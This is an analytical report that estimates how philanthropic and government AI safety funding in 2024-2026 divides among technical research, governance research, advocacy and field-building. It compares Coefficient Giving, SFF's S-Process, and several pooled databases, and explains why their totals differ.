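| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (two years) | 11.5 | Governance research | Governance research |
| Oxford AI Governance Initiative | 5.4 | Governance research | Governance research |
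| Epoch AI | 4.1 | Technical | Governance research |
| MIT, on AI trends and impacts | 3.6 | Technical | Governance research |
| GovAI | 3.0 | Governance research | Governance research |
| Global Shield | 2.3 | Advocacy | Advocacy |
| Palisade Research | 2.1 | Technical | Advocacy |
| Total | 122.9 | | |

In the lower count, technical research gets 61% of the money, field-building 21%, governance research 16% and advocacy 2%. In the higher count, technical research gets 45%, governance research 30%, field-building 21% and advocacy 4%. Governance research and advocacy together get 18% to 34%.

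FAR.AI accounts for half of the gap between the two counts. The entry for its grant lists a larger technical research team with internships and fellowships, a governance team and related costs, but gives no breakdown of the money. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes the year's funding as paying for research and field-building. The one-third share for governance in the higher count is therefore a guess, and probably too high.

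Palisade Research is hard to place for a different reason. According to Longterm Wiki's *Palisade Research — General Support (2025)*, it studies what AI systems can do in areas such as hacking and deception, which is technical work. But another commenter under the forum post listed it among advocacy groups, and both descriptions could be right if it uses its experiments to persuade the public. Redwood is easier to place, because TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that the money came from the funder's technical safety programme, for work on controlling AI systems and on models that only pretend to share their developers' goals.

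The policy grants are mostly smaller, and the largest is unrestricted. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* lists it as $11,510,081 to a think tank that works on AI policy and standards, the governance of computing power, and international agreements. Some of that money may pay for lobbying, so the true figure for advocacy could be a little higher than either count.

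If the grants to FAR.AI, BlueDot and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy are spread over their terms and the others are counted in full, the total falls to $81.0m. Field-building's share falls from 21% to 11%, because BlueDot's is the only field-building grant in the table. Governance and advocacy in the lower count rise only slightly, from 18% to 20%. The choice of counting date therefore affects field-building's share more than the share that goes to policy.

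These ten awards make up 30% of what the two funds list for 2025, and they are not a random sample. They leave out the grants to RAND and the Center for a New American Security, which would raise the governance share. If the technical team's grants came to between $150m and $200m, they would be 37% to 49% of the two funds' listed total. The technical share for 2025 was therefore probably nearer 45% than 61%.

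### 2026 to date

For 2026, the database listed 75 grants worth $240.6m from the AI fund and 13 worth $46.3m from the GCR Opportunities Fund by 1 November, a total of $286.9m. Coefficient Giving says it committed $352m to its AI portfolio in August alone, more than the database listed for the year to that date.

The largest missing grant is $160m for Resolution, a new organisation that Geoffrey Irving leads and that works on rigorous methods for alignment. It is the funder's largest AI safety grant so far. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108m of this is a base amount and that the other $52m depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. An estimator could therefore record the grant as $108m or $160m. The base also includes a small budget for Resolution to make grants, which could later be counted twice.

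According to Manifund, the list also lacks a grant of more than $70m over two years to Redwood and a $10m grant for an institute to get leading mathematicians working on AI safety. The three missing grants, all for technical research, add up to at least $240m, about as much as everything the AI fund lists for 2026. Calculating the 2026 split from the public list alone therefore makes technical research look much smaller than it is.

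Also in 2026, Kairos, which supports university groups and runs other programmes to bring people into the field, raised $50m for two years. Epoch's renewal is worth $68m over three years, more than double what the funder had given it in the previous four. If Epoch counts as governance research, technical research receives 67% of the $358m from these two grants and the three unlisted ones, governance research 19% and field-building 14%. Counting only Resolution's base amount lowers the technical share to 61%. None of the five grants is for advocacy, but the funder or the recipients chose to publicise them, and lobbying groups may have less reason to announce theirs.

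Most of the grants over $20m that the funder has ever made for catastrophic risks date from 2026. That September it launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to found AI safety organisations. It offers $20m to more than $200m to those ready to grow quickly. A few such awards could change the split for a whole year, as the grants to OpenAI and CSET did.

The funder also expects to commit more than $1bn in 2026, but accounts differ on what that covers. Manifund says the $1bn is for catastrophic risks, which would include pandemics as well as AI. In the funder's own post, the figure follows directly from the totals for technical safety, security and field-building, and biosecurity has a separate total of more than $150m so far this year. That would mean more than $1bn for AI alone.

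Berger's figures in TNW's article fit Manifund's description better. He expects the funder to give away $2bn across all causes in 2026, about half of it to global health charities that the charity evaluator GiveWell recommends. The other $1bn or so would have to cover AI, biosecurity, farm animal welfare and all other causes. If biosecurity gets at least $150m of that, AI can get no more than about $850m. Both accounts could be right if Berger was counting money paid out during the year and the post was counting multi-year commitments. Until the funder publishes a breakdown, it is safer to treat $1bn as an upper limit on its 2026 AI safety giving than as an estimate.

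## The recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund

SFF lists each grant round on a single page, with every recipient, amount and group of recommenders, so its grants are easier to split by type of work than Coefficient Giving's. Manifund puts SFF's yearly totals at $33m in 2023, $41m in 2024, $35m in 2025 and $64m in 2026.

The totals don't all cover the same rounds. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* shows that in 2024 SFF also ran a separate round for hardware-enabled guarantees, which are devices built into AI chips to enforce limits on their use. The fall from $41m to $35m may therefore reflect fewer rounds rather than less interest in the main one. The 2026 total leaves out three smaller rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, whose results SFF expected to publish in November.

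### From several opinions to one list

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recruits outside evaluators, called recommenders, rather than having a permanent team pick the grants. It combines their opinions using software it calls the S-Process. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes how twelve recommenders advised Tallinn that year, with six on a Main Track, three on a Freedom Track and three on a Fairness Track.

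Each recommender draws a curve estimating how much good an extra dollar would do at an organisation, depending on how much money it already has. The recommenders adjust their curves as they discuss the applications. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, to record how much he values letting each of them direct more of his money. The software then calculates the grants. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a post about a newer platform that uses the same process, describes participants taking turns giving to whichever remaining opportunity they value most.

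Suppose a recommender rates the first $100,000 for a laboratory at 10, the second $100,000 at 6, and the first $100,000 for a think tank at 8. With $200,000 to direct, she gives $100,000 to the laboratory and then $100,000 to the think tank. If a colleague has already given the laboratory $100,000, she gives to the think tank first and then gives the laboratory its second $100,000.

SFF also adds a simulated recommender whose curves average everyone else's, and Tallinn can adjust the final amounts. The process favours organisations that at least one recommender is excited about, so the list doesn't reflect the group's average opinion. For example, the Freedom Track recommended $1.002m of the $1.014m for PIBBSS, a research and fellowship organisation.

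The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a quick "speculation grant", because receiving one guarantees an application a place in the round. About 40 people can approve these grants, each from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000, and SFF normally deducts the grant from the final recommendation.

The list is easy to sort because many recipients are small and do one main thing, and larger institutions appear by project. For example, the entry for RAND, a large US policy research institute, is for its Technology and Security Policy Center, and two teams at the think tank Rethink Priorities have separate entries. The 88 entries for 2025 also add up to $34.33m, which matches SFF's total for the round. However, the purpose of every grant is listed as some form of "general support", so anyone sorting the list has to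 know what the recipients do.

### The 2025 round by cause

In one published breakdown of the 2025 round by cause, AI accounts for $29.4m of $34.2m, or 86%. The breakdown covers 89 organisations, while SFF's list now has 88 entries, and its total is about $0.1m lower than the list's, perhaps because SFF changed the list later.

The breakdown assigns each organisation one or two causes. The minimum for AI, $28.2m, counts only organisations that clearly work mainly or only on AI. The maximum, $30.6m, also counts the full grants of organisations assigned to both AI and another cause, as if all the money were for AI. The best guess is the average of the two. This splits the grant of an organisation with two causes equally between them, so the best guesses for all the causes add up to the total.

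This method separates causes well because few organisations combine AI with another cause. Far more combine different types of work, so the method gives much wider ranges when it separates research from advocacy.

### The 2025 round by type of work

The table below applies the minimum and maximum method to all 88 entries, sorted by what each recipient mainly does. This is an original count that neither SFF nor the recipients have checked. It excludes $6.0m, of which $2.3m went to biosecurity and about $1.2m to projects listed without descriptions, such as Medronho and Missing Measures. The rest of the excluded money went to work such as forecasting, fertility and longevity. The shares are of the remaining $28.3m.

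| Type of work | Minimum, $m | Maximum, $m | Average, $m | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 4.8 | 8.4 | 6.6 | 23% |
| Governance research | 6.6 | 12.1 | 9.4 | 33% |
| Lobbying | 1.2 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 11% |
| Public communication | 0.8 | 8.8 | 4.8 | 17% |
| Grassroots activism | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1% |
| Field-building | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 15% |

Advocacy as a whole got between 16% and 41% of the money, averaging 28%. The 16% is higher than the sum of the minimums for the three kinds of advocacy because some groups mix two kinds. For example, the AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI and presses for regulation, could be classified as lobbying or public communication, but it is advocacy either way.

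All of the uncertainty in the table comes from seventeen mixed organisations, with $12.4m between them. Five of these are among the eight recipients of more than $1m, and those five account for 60% of the $12.4m.

| Recipient | Total, $m | From the Freedom Track, $m | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 2.04 | 0.36 | Governance research or public communication |
| AI Policy Institute | 1.64 | 0.58 | Lobbying or public communication |
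| MIRI | 1.61 | 1.56 | Governance research or public communication |
| SecureDNA | 1.50 | 0.08 | Outside AI safety |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | 1.31 | 0.03 | Field-building |
| Palisade Research | 1.13 | 0.44 | Technical research or public communication |
| RAND | 1.02 | 0.75 | Governance research |
| PIBBSS | 1.01 | 1.00 | Technical research or field-building |

The AI Futures Project is hard to classify because its best-known work, *AI 2027*, is a scenario forecast written for a wide audience. Farquhar could treat nearly all of MIRI's 2017 budget as technical research, but by 2025 MIRI worked mainly on policy and on persuading the public that superintelligence is dangerous. Counting MIRI's entire grant as public communication would raise the advocacy share from 28% to 31%.

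Of the small figures, only the one for grassroots activism is fairly reliable, because the only recipient that might belong in that category is Encode, a youth-led group that also lobbies. PauseAI is not on the list of recipients.

Lobbying is easier to identify in SFF's list of grants than in a foundation's records. SFF lists Tallinn himself as the source of every grant, and the recipients include the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies in Washington and received $772,000. Its sister charity, the Center for AI Safety, is listed separately. For a think tank such as the Foundation for American Innovation, which received $777,000, lobbying is no easier to identify than in Coefficient Giving's list.

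*The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025), a guide for donors by Zvi Mowshowitz, a Freedom Track recommender that year, groups organisations by the kind of work they do. Its categories overlap, and it lists the Effective Institutions Project twice, once for its flagship initiatives and once as a donation advisor. Mowshowitz also warned that recommenders had no time to investigate every promising application seriously and had to rely on rules of thumb. The split by type of work therefore partly reflects what a dozen recommenders already knew about.

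### The Freedom Track and the 2026 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) said its Freedom Track was for work on preventing concentrations of authority and for uses of AI that strengthen human freedom. Its topics included free speech, privacy, private property and the sovereignty of self-governing territories. The Fairness Track was for using AI to empower people who have little power. SFF expected each of these two tracks to distribute $2m to $4m in 2026, and the Main Track to distribute $10m to $20m.

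The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63.13m across 115 grants in its 2026 main round, according to Manifund. The expected total was $14m to $28m. The Freedom Track accounted for $31.22m, about half the recommended total and nearly eight times the top of its estimated range. The Main Track accounted for $13.49m, the Fairness Track for $8.02m and the simulated average recommender for $10.40m.

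Recommenders on every track can fund any eligible application, so the Freedom Track's $31m is the amount its three recommenders directed, not the amount that went to projects about freedom. The two amounts also differed in 2025, when the track directed $13.99m against an estimate of $2m to $4m. Applications that had asked for consideration under freedom, including those that also asked under fairness, received $11.82m from all the recommenders combined that year. At least $2.2m of the track's money therefore went to applications that had not asked for consideration under freedom, and the true figure is probably much higher.

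The track's largest recommendations in 2025 were for ordinary AI safety grants to MIRI, PIBBSS, RAND and ACS Research, an alignment research group in Prague. Almost all of MIRI's total came from this track, with only $46,000 from the Main Track. MIRI's chief executive and its president were both Main Track recommenders and may have stayed out of the decision, which could explain the small amount.

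SFF's total nearly doubled in 2026, and almost all of the growth came from a second donor, Moskovitz. He gives mainly through Coefficient Giving but is funding $29.03m of this round. Tallinn is funding the other $34.10m, slightly less than the $34.33m recommended to him in 2025.

If the 2026 round had the same mix as 2025, about $15m (range $8m to $21m) would go to advocacy. This is only a rough guide, because SFF changes its recommenders every round and Moskovitz's preferences may differ from Tallinn's.

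### Tallinn's wish to restrict AI

Tallinn gives recommenders a statement of his priorities. *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira, 2026), a post by a Main Track recommender inviting applications, divides the priorities on AI extinction risk into restrictive and constructive efforts. The restrictive ones include certification of large data centres, speed limits on training runs, liability laws, committees that could veto the release of large models, and global off switches. The constructive ones include AI for health, hardware controls, and ways to make an uncontrollable AI more likely to treat people well. According to Shapira, Tallinn is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, so some of the money for restricting AI may come from Anthropic's growth.

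In the 2025 count, lobbying got about 11% and governance research got three times as much, although most of the restrictive list would need new laws. Five recipients that campaign for legal limits on AI companies (the AI Policy Institute, MIRI, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and the Secure AI Project) got $4.9m between them, or 14% of the round. MIRI wants an international halt to the race towards superintelligence, while Encode and the Secure AI Project backed SB 53, a far milder law.

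This is some evidence that Tallinn's wish affected the grants, but not that it dominated them. The type of work a grant funds is also a poor guide to whether it supports restrictions on AI. A research group could design the inspection system that a speed limit would need, engineers could build the off switch, and a think tank could lobby against a speed limit. Tallinn also influences the result indirectly, mainly through how much he defers to each recommender, so the list reflects both his priorities and theirs.

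### Pledges and later changes

The amounts on SFF's list are recommendations, and some may never be paid. In 2025, $9.7m of the $34.33m was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises outside money by a deadline. Pledges made up $1.39m of the $1.61m recommended for MIRI. FAR.AI chose a matching rate of 25 cents per outside dollar, so it had to raise about $2.9m to collect its full $719,000. Excluding the $8.8m of pledges that SFF itemises would raise the advocacy share from 28% to 33%.

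When a speculation grant is larger than the final recommendation, the recipient keeps the larger sum. The Secure AI Project, for example, had a recommendation of $383,000 but a speculation grant of $520,000. These excesses came to $0.59m in 2025 and brought the total SFF expected to distribute to $34.92m. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) separately lists what recommenders would support beyond Tallinn's money. Those amounts are suggestions to other donors and do not belong in a count of grants.

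The 2026 list changed soon after SFF published it on 30 September. By 15 October the round's total was about $1.4m lower, according to Manifund, and SFF had also lowered its reported total for all giving since 2019. On 3 October SFF withdrew a recommendation to fund the alignment researcher John Wentworth over public statements that it called objectionable. He no longer appears on the list, although he had already received a speculation grant. Figures from the list are best cited with the date they were copied, because the current page can omit money that SFF's donors have already paid.

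Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that helps run the rounds, admitted that its 2026 process had caused confusion and that it had not gone ahead with some applications that evaluators wanted to fund. It said it did not want to recommend money for work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public debate about AI. This rule is more likely to exclude campaign groups than technical researchers, so the published 2026 list probably understates how much advocacy the evaluators were willing to fund.

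The company also asked nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants where people disagreed about whether the good outweighed the harm. It says that this advisory panel cannot approve or veto grants, and that its earlier messages wrongly suggested otherwise. Only four of the nine have been named, and three of those, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, received SFF grants in 2025. A controversial group could be missing from the 2026 list because of the recommenders, the donors, the company or the panel's advice, so its absence is weak evidence of what Tallinn or Moskovitz wanted to fund.

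## Databases that pool many funders

A single funder's list reflects its habits, and one large award or a new set of recommenders can change its split for a year. Pooling many funders' records should even out some of this variation, and three tallies have tried it. Stephen McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, last updated in January 2025, adds up the grants of the main AI safety funds. The compilation of 323 events in the field's history assigns grants to research directions, such as evaluations or governance. Trace, the database that Manifund launched in August 2026, covers far more grants than the compilation.

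McAleese divides the money by fund and year, not by type of work. He says he counts research on risks from advanced AI and leaves out nearer concerns such as jobs, privacy and disinformation. But his examples of grants include $250,000 from SFF to the Campaign for Responsible AI, so his totals include some policy work.

To avoid counting regranted money twice, he subtracted Open Philanthropy's payments to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a pooled fund that makes small grants, from Open Philanthropy's total. Those payments made up about 40% of the LTFF's 2022 income. He also left out a 2021 cryptocurrency gift to FLI worth $665m, about twice his all-time total for Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants. Including it would have made every other donor look minor that year, although FLI could have spent only a fraction of it at the time.

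### The compilation's 79 entries

The compiler assigns $680.0m of his $763.6m in itemised grants to a direction. Field-building is the largest direction, with 43% of the $763.6m, and evaluations received $96.7m, or 13%.

The $763.6m comes from only 79 entries, which average $9.7m each. By McAleese's count, Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants had a mean of $1.67m and a median of $257,000. The compilation is therefore mostly a list of large awards and whole programmes, and some entries combine many grants. Its $144.0m for SFF matches the sum of SFF's yearly totals from 2020 to 2025, although SFF made 88 grants in 2025 alone. Those totals also include grants outside AI, which made up about 14% of the 2025 round.

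Only $83.6m in the whole compilation is unassigned, so at least $60.4m of the SFF money must be assigned to a named direction. The compilation has too few entries for the compiler to have sorted SFF's grants one by one, so part of the published split depends on a judgement about what SFF as a whole was funding.

Smaller grants can also be missing, which affects one of the compiler's main findings. He multiplies the money each direction received by the field's average number of papers per grant dollar, then compares the result with the number of papers the direction produced. Interpretability has about 37 times as many papers as its $1.04m would predict. But McAleese lists one $2.6m grant for interpretability research from Open Philanthropy to EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, in November 2023. Adding it raises the total to $3.64m and cuts the factor to about 11. The compiler also leaves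 out the $50m that investors put into Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. If that money counted too, interpretability would have slightly fewer papers than its funding predicts.

### Government money

Governments account for $339.0m of the $763.6m, or 44%. This includes $159.0m from the UK's AI Security Institute and the taskforce that preceded it, $74.0m from the British research agency ARIA, and $36.5m from Canada's institute. Smaller sums come from Australia, the US and the EU.

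The compiler's field-building figure includes the UK taskforce's £100m budget ($125m at his exchange rate), which would fit better under evaluations. The table shows the effect of moving the taskforce there, and the effect of removing all government money.

| Treatment | Total, $m | Field-building | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| As compiled | 763.6 | 326.1 (43%) | 96.7 (13%) |
| UK taskforce moved to evaluations | 763.6 | 201.1 (26%) | 221.7 (29%) |
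| All government money removed | 424.6 | 201.1 (47%) | 20.7 (5%) |

Moving one entry can put evaluations ahead of field-building. The last row assumes that the taskforce is the only government entry under field-building. If the UK institute's Alignment Project is also there, the field-building share is 39%.

Governments provide almost four-fifths of the money for evaluations, so a split that includes them will make testing models look like a high priority for the field, even though private donors gave very little under the name of evaluations. Including government money also reduces the share of any use that governments don't fund by 44%. If advocacy received 10% of the private money, for example, it would receive 5.6% of the combined total.

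Over the whole period, the compiler's itemised figures total $415.4m for philanthropy and $339.0m for governments. Using Open Philanthropy's yearly totals instead of its itemised grants would raise philanthropy to $543.1m. He nevertheless concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, which may be right for new money since then.

The government figures also mix several kinds of money. Canada's covers five years and Australia's covers four, and both are programme budgets, which may differ from what the institutes spend. The total leaves out the UK institute's running budget of about £50m a year but includes some private money, because Open Philanthropy supplied $5m of the $20m for a US National Science Foundation research programme, and companies and foundations paid into the Alignment Project.

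### The rise in governance money

The compiler's yearly figures for governance rise from $0.4m in 2018 to $18.4m in 2023, which he describes as a 46-fold increase and an explosion after ChatGPT. His series has no figure for 2019, the year of the $55m CSET grant.

The 2020 figure is $1.5m, so it can't include a yearly share of the CSET grant, which would be $11m. If the series includes the grant at all, it must count all of it in 2019, which would mean governance funding fell by at least 97% the next year. The table spreads the grant evenly over its five years.

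| Year | Governance as compiled, $m | With CSET spread over 2019–2023, $m |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2019 | no figure | at least 11.0 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 12.5 |
| 2021 | 3.6 | 14.6 |
| 2022 | 10.3 | 21.3 |
| 2023 | 18.4 | 29.4 |

Funding rose about twelvefold from 2020 to 2023 in the data as compiled, but 2.4-fold with CSET included. Including CSET increases the rise since 2018 to 74-fold, though most of that proportional growth came in 2019, when a single funder founded a think tank.

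The release of ChatGPT accounts for less of this growth than the compiler suggests. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and by his own figures governance funding had already grown sevenfold between 2020 and 2022. Funding then grew by 79% in 2023, and that $8.1m rise was the largest yearly increase in dollars, so public interest in ChatGPT may have contributed to it.

The series probably covers only Open Philanthropy. Its 2023 figures, $24.6m for technical safety and $18.4m for governance, add up to $43.0m, close to the roughly $46m that McAleese finds Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety that year. SFF gave tens of millions more in 2023, some of it to governance groups, so a series for the whole field should show a higher total.

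By the compiler's figures, governance received 43% of the 2023 money and technical research 57%. Including CSET's yearly $11m raises the governance share to 54%. Long technical grants should also be spread over their terms. McAleese mentions one of $11m over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2021, which adds $2.2m to technical research in 2023 and lowers the governance share to 52%.

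Even that may overstate governance's share. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists the CSET grant under risks from advanced AI but describes the centre's subject as security and emerging technologies in general. Counting half of the grant, as Farquhar might have done for an organisation partly focused on AI risk, gives a share of 47%. Governance research and technical research therefore seem to have received roughly equal amounts from the largest funder in 2023, whereas the compiler's series shows a clear technical lead.

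Counting company spending would shift the split back towards technical work. McAleese estimates that four AI companies spent about $32m a year on safety teams (range $19m to $54m). He multiplied the number of staff by their salaries and roughly doubled the result to cover other costs. The doubling is a rule of thumb, and the actual ratio varies. Total spending was 1.6 times wages at MIRI and 3.3 times at Redwood Research. Adding $32m to the compiler's technical figure for 2023 cuts the governance share from 43% to 25%. Using the MIRI ratio instead of doubling would make the share about 27%, and using the Redwood ratio would make it about 19%.

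### One funder, several totals

The tallies differ even on how much individual funders gave. McAleese puts Open Philanthropy's giving at $336m, while the compilation has $176.8m in itemised grants and $304.5m in yearly totals. Open Philanthropy's own figure is more than $450m by the spring of 2025.

The lowest figure is the easiest to explain because the compiler didn't try to list every grant. The grants he describes to OpenAI, CSET and Redwood Research total $110.4m, which would be 62% of the $176.8m.

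Much of the gap between the other figures may come from 2024. The compiler counts about $28m for that year, using the public database and including only technical safety. He notes that Open Philanthropy puts the figure at about $50m, which would raise his total to about $326m, within $10m of McAleese's. Using Open Philanthropy's $168m for technical safety, security and field-building instead would give about $444m, close to its own $450m. This match could be partly luck, since the $168m may include grants filed under other headings, but it suggests that the choice of what to count in a single year can matter more than the whole early record.

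Dividing McAleese's total by the average grant size gives about 200 grants, while the funder reported more than 320. Some of the difference must come from scope and some from the extra months in early 2025.

The discrepancy in SFF's figures is more worrying because the sources disagree even on the direction of change. The compilation shows SFF's giving falling by 43%, from $42.3m in 2023 to $24.0m in 2024, while SFF's own chart, as Manifund reports it, shows it rising by 24%, from $33m to $41m. The two series agree on 2025. One may date a round by when SFF announced it and the other by when the money went out, in which case neither is wrong.

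The most recent year in these databases is usually the least complete. *Historical EA Funding Data 2025 Update*, a pooled tally of giving in the effective altruism movement, seemed to show a sharp fall in grants from GiveWell. A reader pointed out in the comments that GiveWell expected to grant $350m that year. The tally was missing $155m of this, or 44%, even though GiveWell is known for publishing its work.

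The three tallies share sources, so comparing them is only a limited check on their accuracy. McAleese worked from Open Philanthropy's grants database, and the compiler took the funder's totals for 2015 to 2023 from a donation aggregator. Manifund lists Coefficient Giving's database and the Donations List Website, an older aggregator, among Trace's sources, and warns that the older site's data is preliminary. An error in a funder's own records would probably appear in all three tallies.

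### Pledged, estimated and listed: the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022, had the shortest life of any large funder. Besides the $160m pledge and the $18.7m in listed AI safety grants, there is McAleese's estimate, based on the fund's grants database, that about $32m went to AI safety projects between February and August, about $20m of it by June.

FTX's share of 2022 funding depends heavily on which of these figures an estimator uses. SFF gave $18.1m that year, according to the compilation. FTX's share of the two funders' combined total would be 51% with the listed grants, 64% with McAleese's estimate and 90% with the pledge.

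FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and recipients had to return many of the listed grants made after 11 August as part of the proceedings. McAleese therefore left out everything after 1 August. Redwood Research received $6.6m from the fund in July, so a cut-off a few weeks earlier would have excluded the largest AI safety grant that either tally mentions.

The pledge does not show how the money would be split between research and advocacy, because the fund had not yet chosen most of the recipients. The listed grants give some idea. Redwood's $6.6m and a $5m grant to the nonprofit Ought to build a research assistant called Elicit would together be 62% of the $18.7m. Both are closer to technical work than to policy, although Elicit is a general research tool with an indirect link to safety.

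According to Manifund, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, the Navigation Fund, once announced that it was giving $20m a year to AI safety. That giving does not seem to have happened, and the announcement is no longer on the fund's website.

### What Trace can and can't divide

*Announcing Trace* reported that the database covered $2.8bn of AI safety funding at launch, with more than 4,500 grants from over 700 funders to over 1,800 recipients. By 1 November 2026, Manifund reported $3.5bn and more than 4,900 grants. The earliest dated grant had moved from 2003 to 2007, so Trace's makers were presumably correcting old records as well as adding new ones.

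Trace is much larger than the compilation because it draws on 23 sources, including funders' own lists, tax filings and disclosures by recipients. Its scope is also looser, and it contains many animal welfare grants that came with the data from Coefficient Giving and EA Funds, the organisation that ran the LTFF.

Trace lets users break funding down by cause area but not by type of work, and a grant for AI safety might pay an engineer or a lobbyist. *Announcing Trace* gives no totals for the cause areas. Trace's main advantage over the other tallies is that users can download every grant and sort the list themselves, though they would have to check the AI-made tags.

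Estimated giving is harder to categorise than itemised grants. JueYan Zhang set up the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) in 2023 to fill urgent gaps. The fund reports making more than 150 grants but publishes no full list. Trace lists an estimated $47m in giving for the fund across 49 records, but itemises only 9% of the money. About $43m has no listed recipient, so assigning it to a category means guessing about the fund as a whole. Excluding it would be no more neutral, because the totals would then cover only donors who publish their grants.

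Trace is useful for showing how a single organisation raised its money. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, received $335,000 through Manifund's regrantors in late 2023, after about $2m from Open Philanthropy and SFF, according to *Regranting in 2026*. Each funder's own list would show only part of this funding.

### The main funders in 2025 and 2026

Manifund's bulletin has the best recent figures on each funder's size, though many are guesses. It includes several funders that are new or little known. The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors and focuses on Asia and Europe. Schmidt Sciences is the science foundation of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and his wife, Wendy. The GTR AI Safety Fund is the project of Jan Beckers, a German technology investor. The Transformative AI Fund replaced the LTFF in August 2026.

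| Funder | 2025, $m | 2026, $m | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Plan for catastrophic risks, including pandemics |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Guess, from its plans |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Target on a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 | Plan in a job advertisement |
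| SFF | 35 | 64 | Published recommendations, main round only |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Its own forecast for its first round |
| AISTOF | 15 (guess) | 40 | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Guess |
| BlueDot Impact | about 0 | 11 | Grants to 1 November, extended to the full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not given | 10 | Guess, from €50m over three to seven years |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Grants to 1 November, extended to the full year |
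| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 | Money left over from the LTFF |

The columns add up to about $566m for 2025 and $1,852m for 2026. Coefficient Giving's share falls from 72% to 54%, but its 2026 figure of $1,000m is better read as an upper limit on its AI giving. The fall also depends heavily on the OpenAI Foundation and Longview, whose 2026 figures are among the least reliable in the table. Longview said only that it expected 2026 to be "substantially bigger" than 2025. The OpenAI Foundation had approved more than $750m in grant agreements across all its programmes by late September and paid out nearly $200m, according to a report in Inside Philanthropy that Manifund cites. Its goal of giving $1bn within a year counts agreements, not cash paid out.

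Grants that could be counted by 1 November come to about $367m, or 20% of the $1,852m total for 2026. Coefficient Giving's database listed $286.9m for the year, SFF had recommended $63.1m, and BlueDot, Manifund and the LTFF had together granted about $17m. Adding the three large Coefficient Giving awards missing from its database raises the share to about a third.

Regranting, which can cause the same money to be counted twice, is a smaller problem here. BlueDot makes grants partly with money from Coefficient Giving, and most of the LTFF's remaining money is going through Lightcone Commons. If every dollar from Lightcone Commons, AISTOF, BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund had already been counted elsewhere, removing the repeats would lower the 2026 total by $108m, or 6%.

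The table also leaves out FLI, which made eight grants worth $7.08m in 2025, more than Manifund did. One grant gave $1m to HITRECORD, a media company, and omitting it makes public communication look a little smaller than it was.

Working out the 2026 split will be difficult, because the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic, Astralis and AISTOF account for $690m, or 37% of the total, and Manifund does not say how many grants any of them expects to make. Their stated interests suggest that they differ from Coefficient Giving. Governance is the only AI programme that Macroscopic names, and Astralis's grantees include a legal institute's EU team and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance. If both spent all of their combined $200m on governance research, its share of the 2026 total would rise by 11 percentage points. The true figure must be lower, because Macroscopic also gives to animal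 welfare and Astralis also funds field-building, including a safety hub in Singapore.

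## A 2025 headcount of governance researchers and advocates

In May 2025, Jason Green-Lowe estimated that the equivalent of 202.5 full-time staff were researching US AI governance and 55.75 were advocating for it, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. Grant records show who received money, but seldom how the recipients' staff spend their time. The estimate is part of *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), a sequence of seven posts arguing that people worried about AI should pay for more political advocacy.

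Green-Lowe had a stake in the result. He ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington group that lobbied Congress for strict AI safety laws, and his sequence opens with an appeal for donations to it. Most of the field's institutional funders had already turned CAIP down.

He also kept his list of names private. He said that some organisations prefer to look like mainstream think tanks, that others fear attacks from politicians such as Senator Ted Cruz, and that a dispute over the list would distract from his argument. He offered to show it to people he trusted who had a specific question. Outsiders therefore can't check the count line by line, but they could repeat it, since he used only public websites and LinkedIn and says the work took a few hours.

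### Who counted as what

Green-Lowe sorted people mainly by job title. He counted researchers, fellows and policy analysts as research staff, and government relations staff, communications directors and engagement specialists as advocates. He classified managers by what their teams did, splitting them half and half where he had to. He divided operations and fundraising staff in proportion to their organisation's mix of research and advocacy. He counted people who seemed to spend only part of their time on AI governance as half.

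He left out government employees, most students, and professors with no tie to a research or advocacy group. He also left out everyone in technical alignment, everyone at organisations devoted to field-building, recruiting, fundraising or conferences, and people who would leave AI entirely to individual companies. For the rest, he made what he calls a snap judgment from their biography about whether they worked on AI governance.

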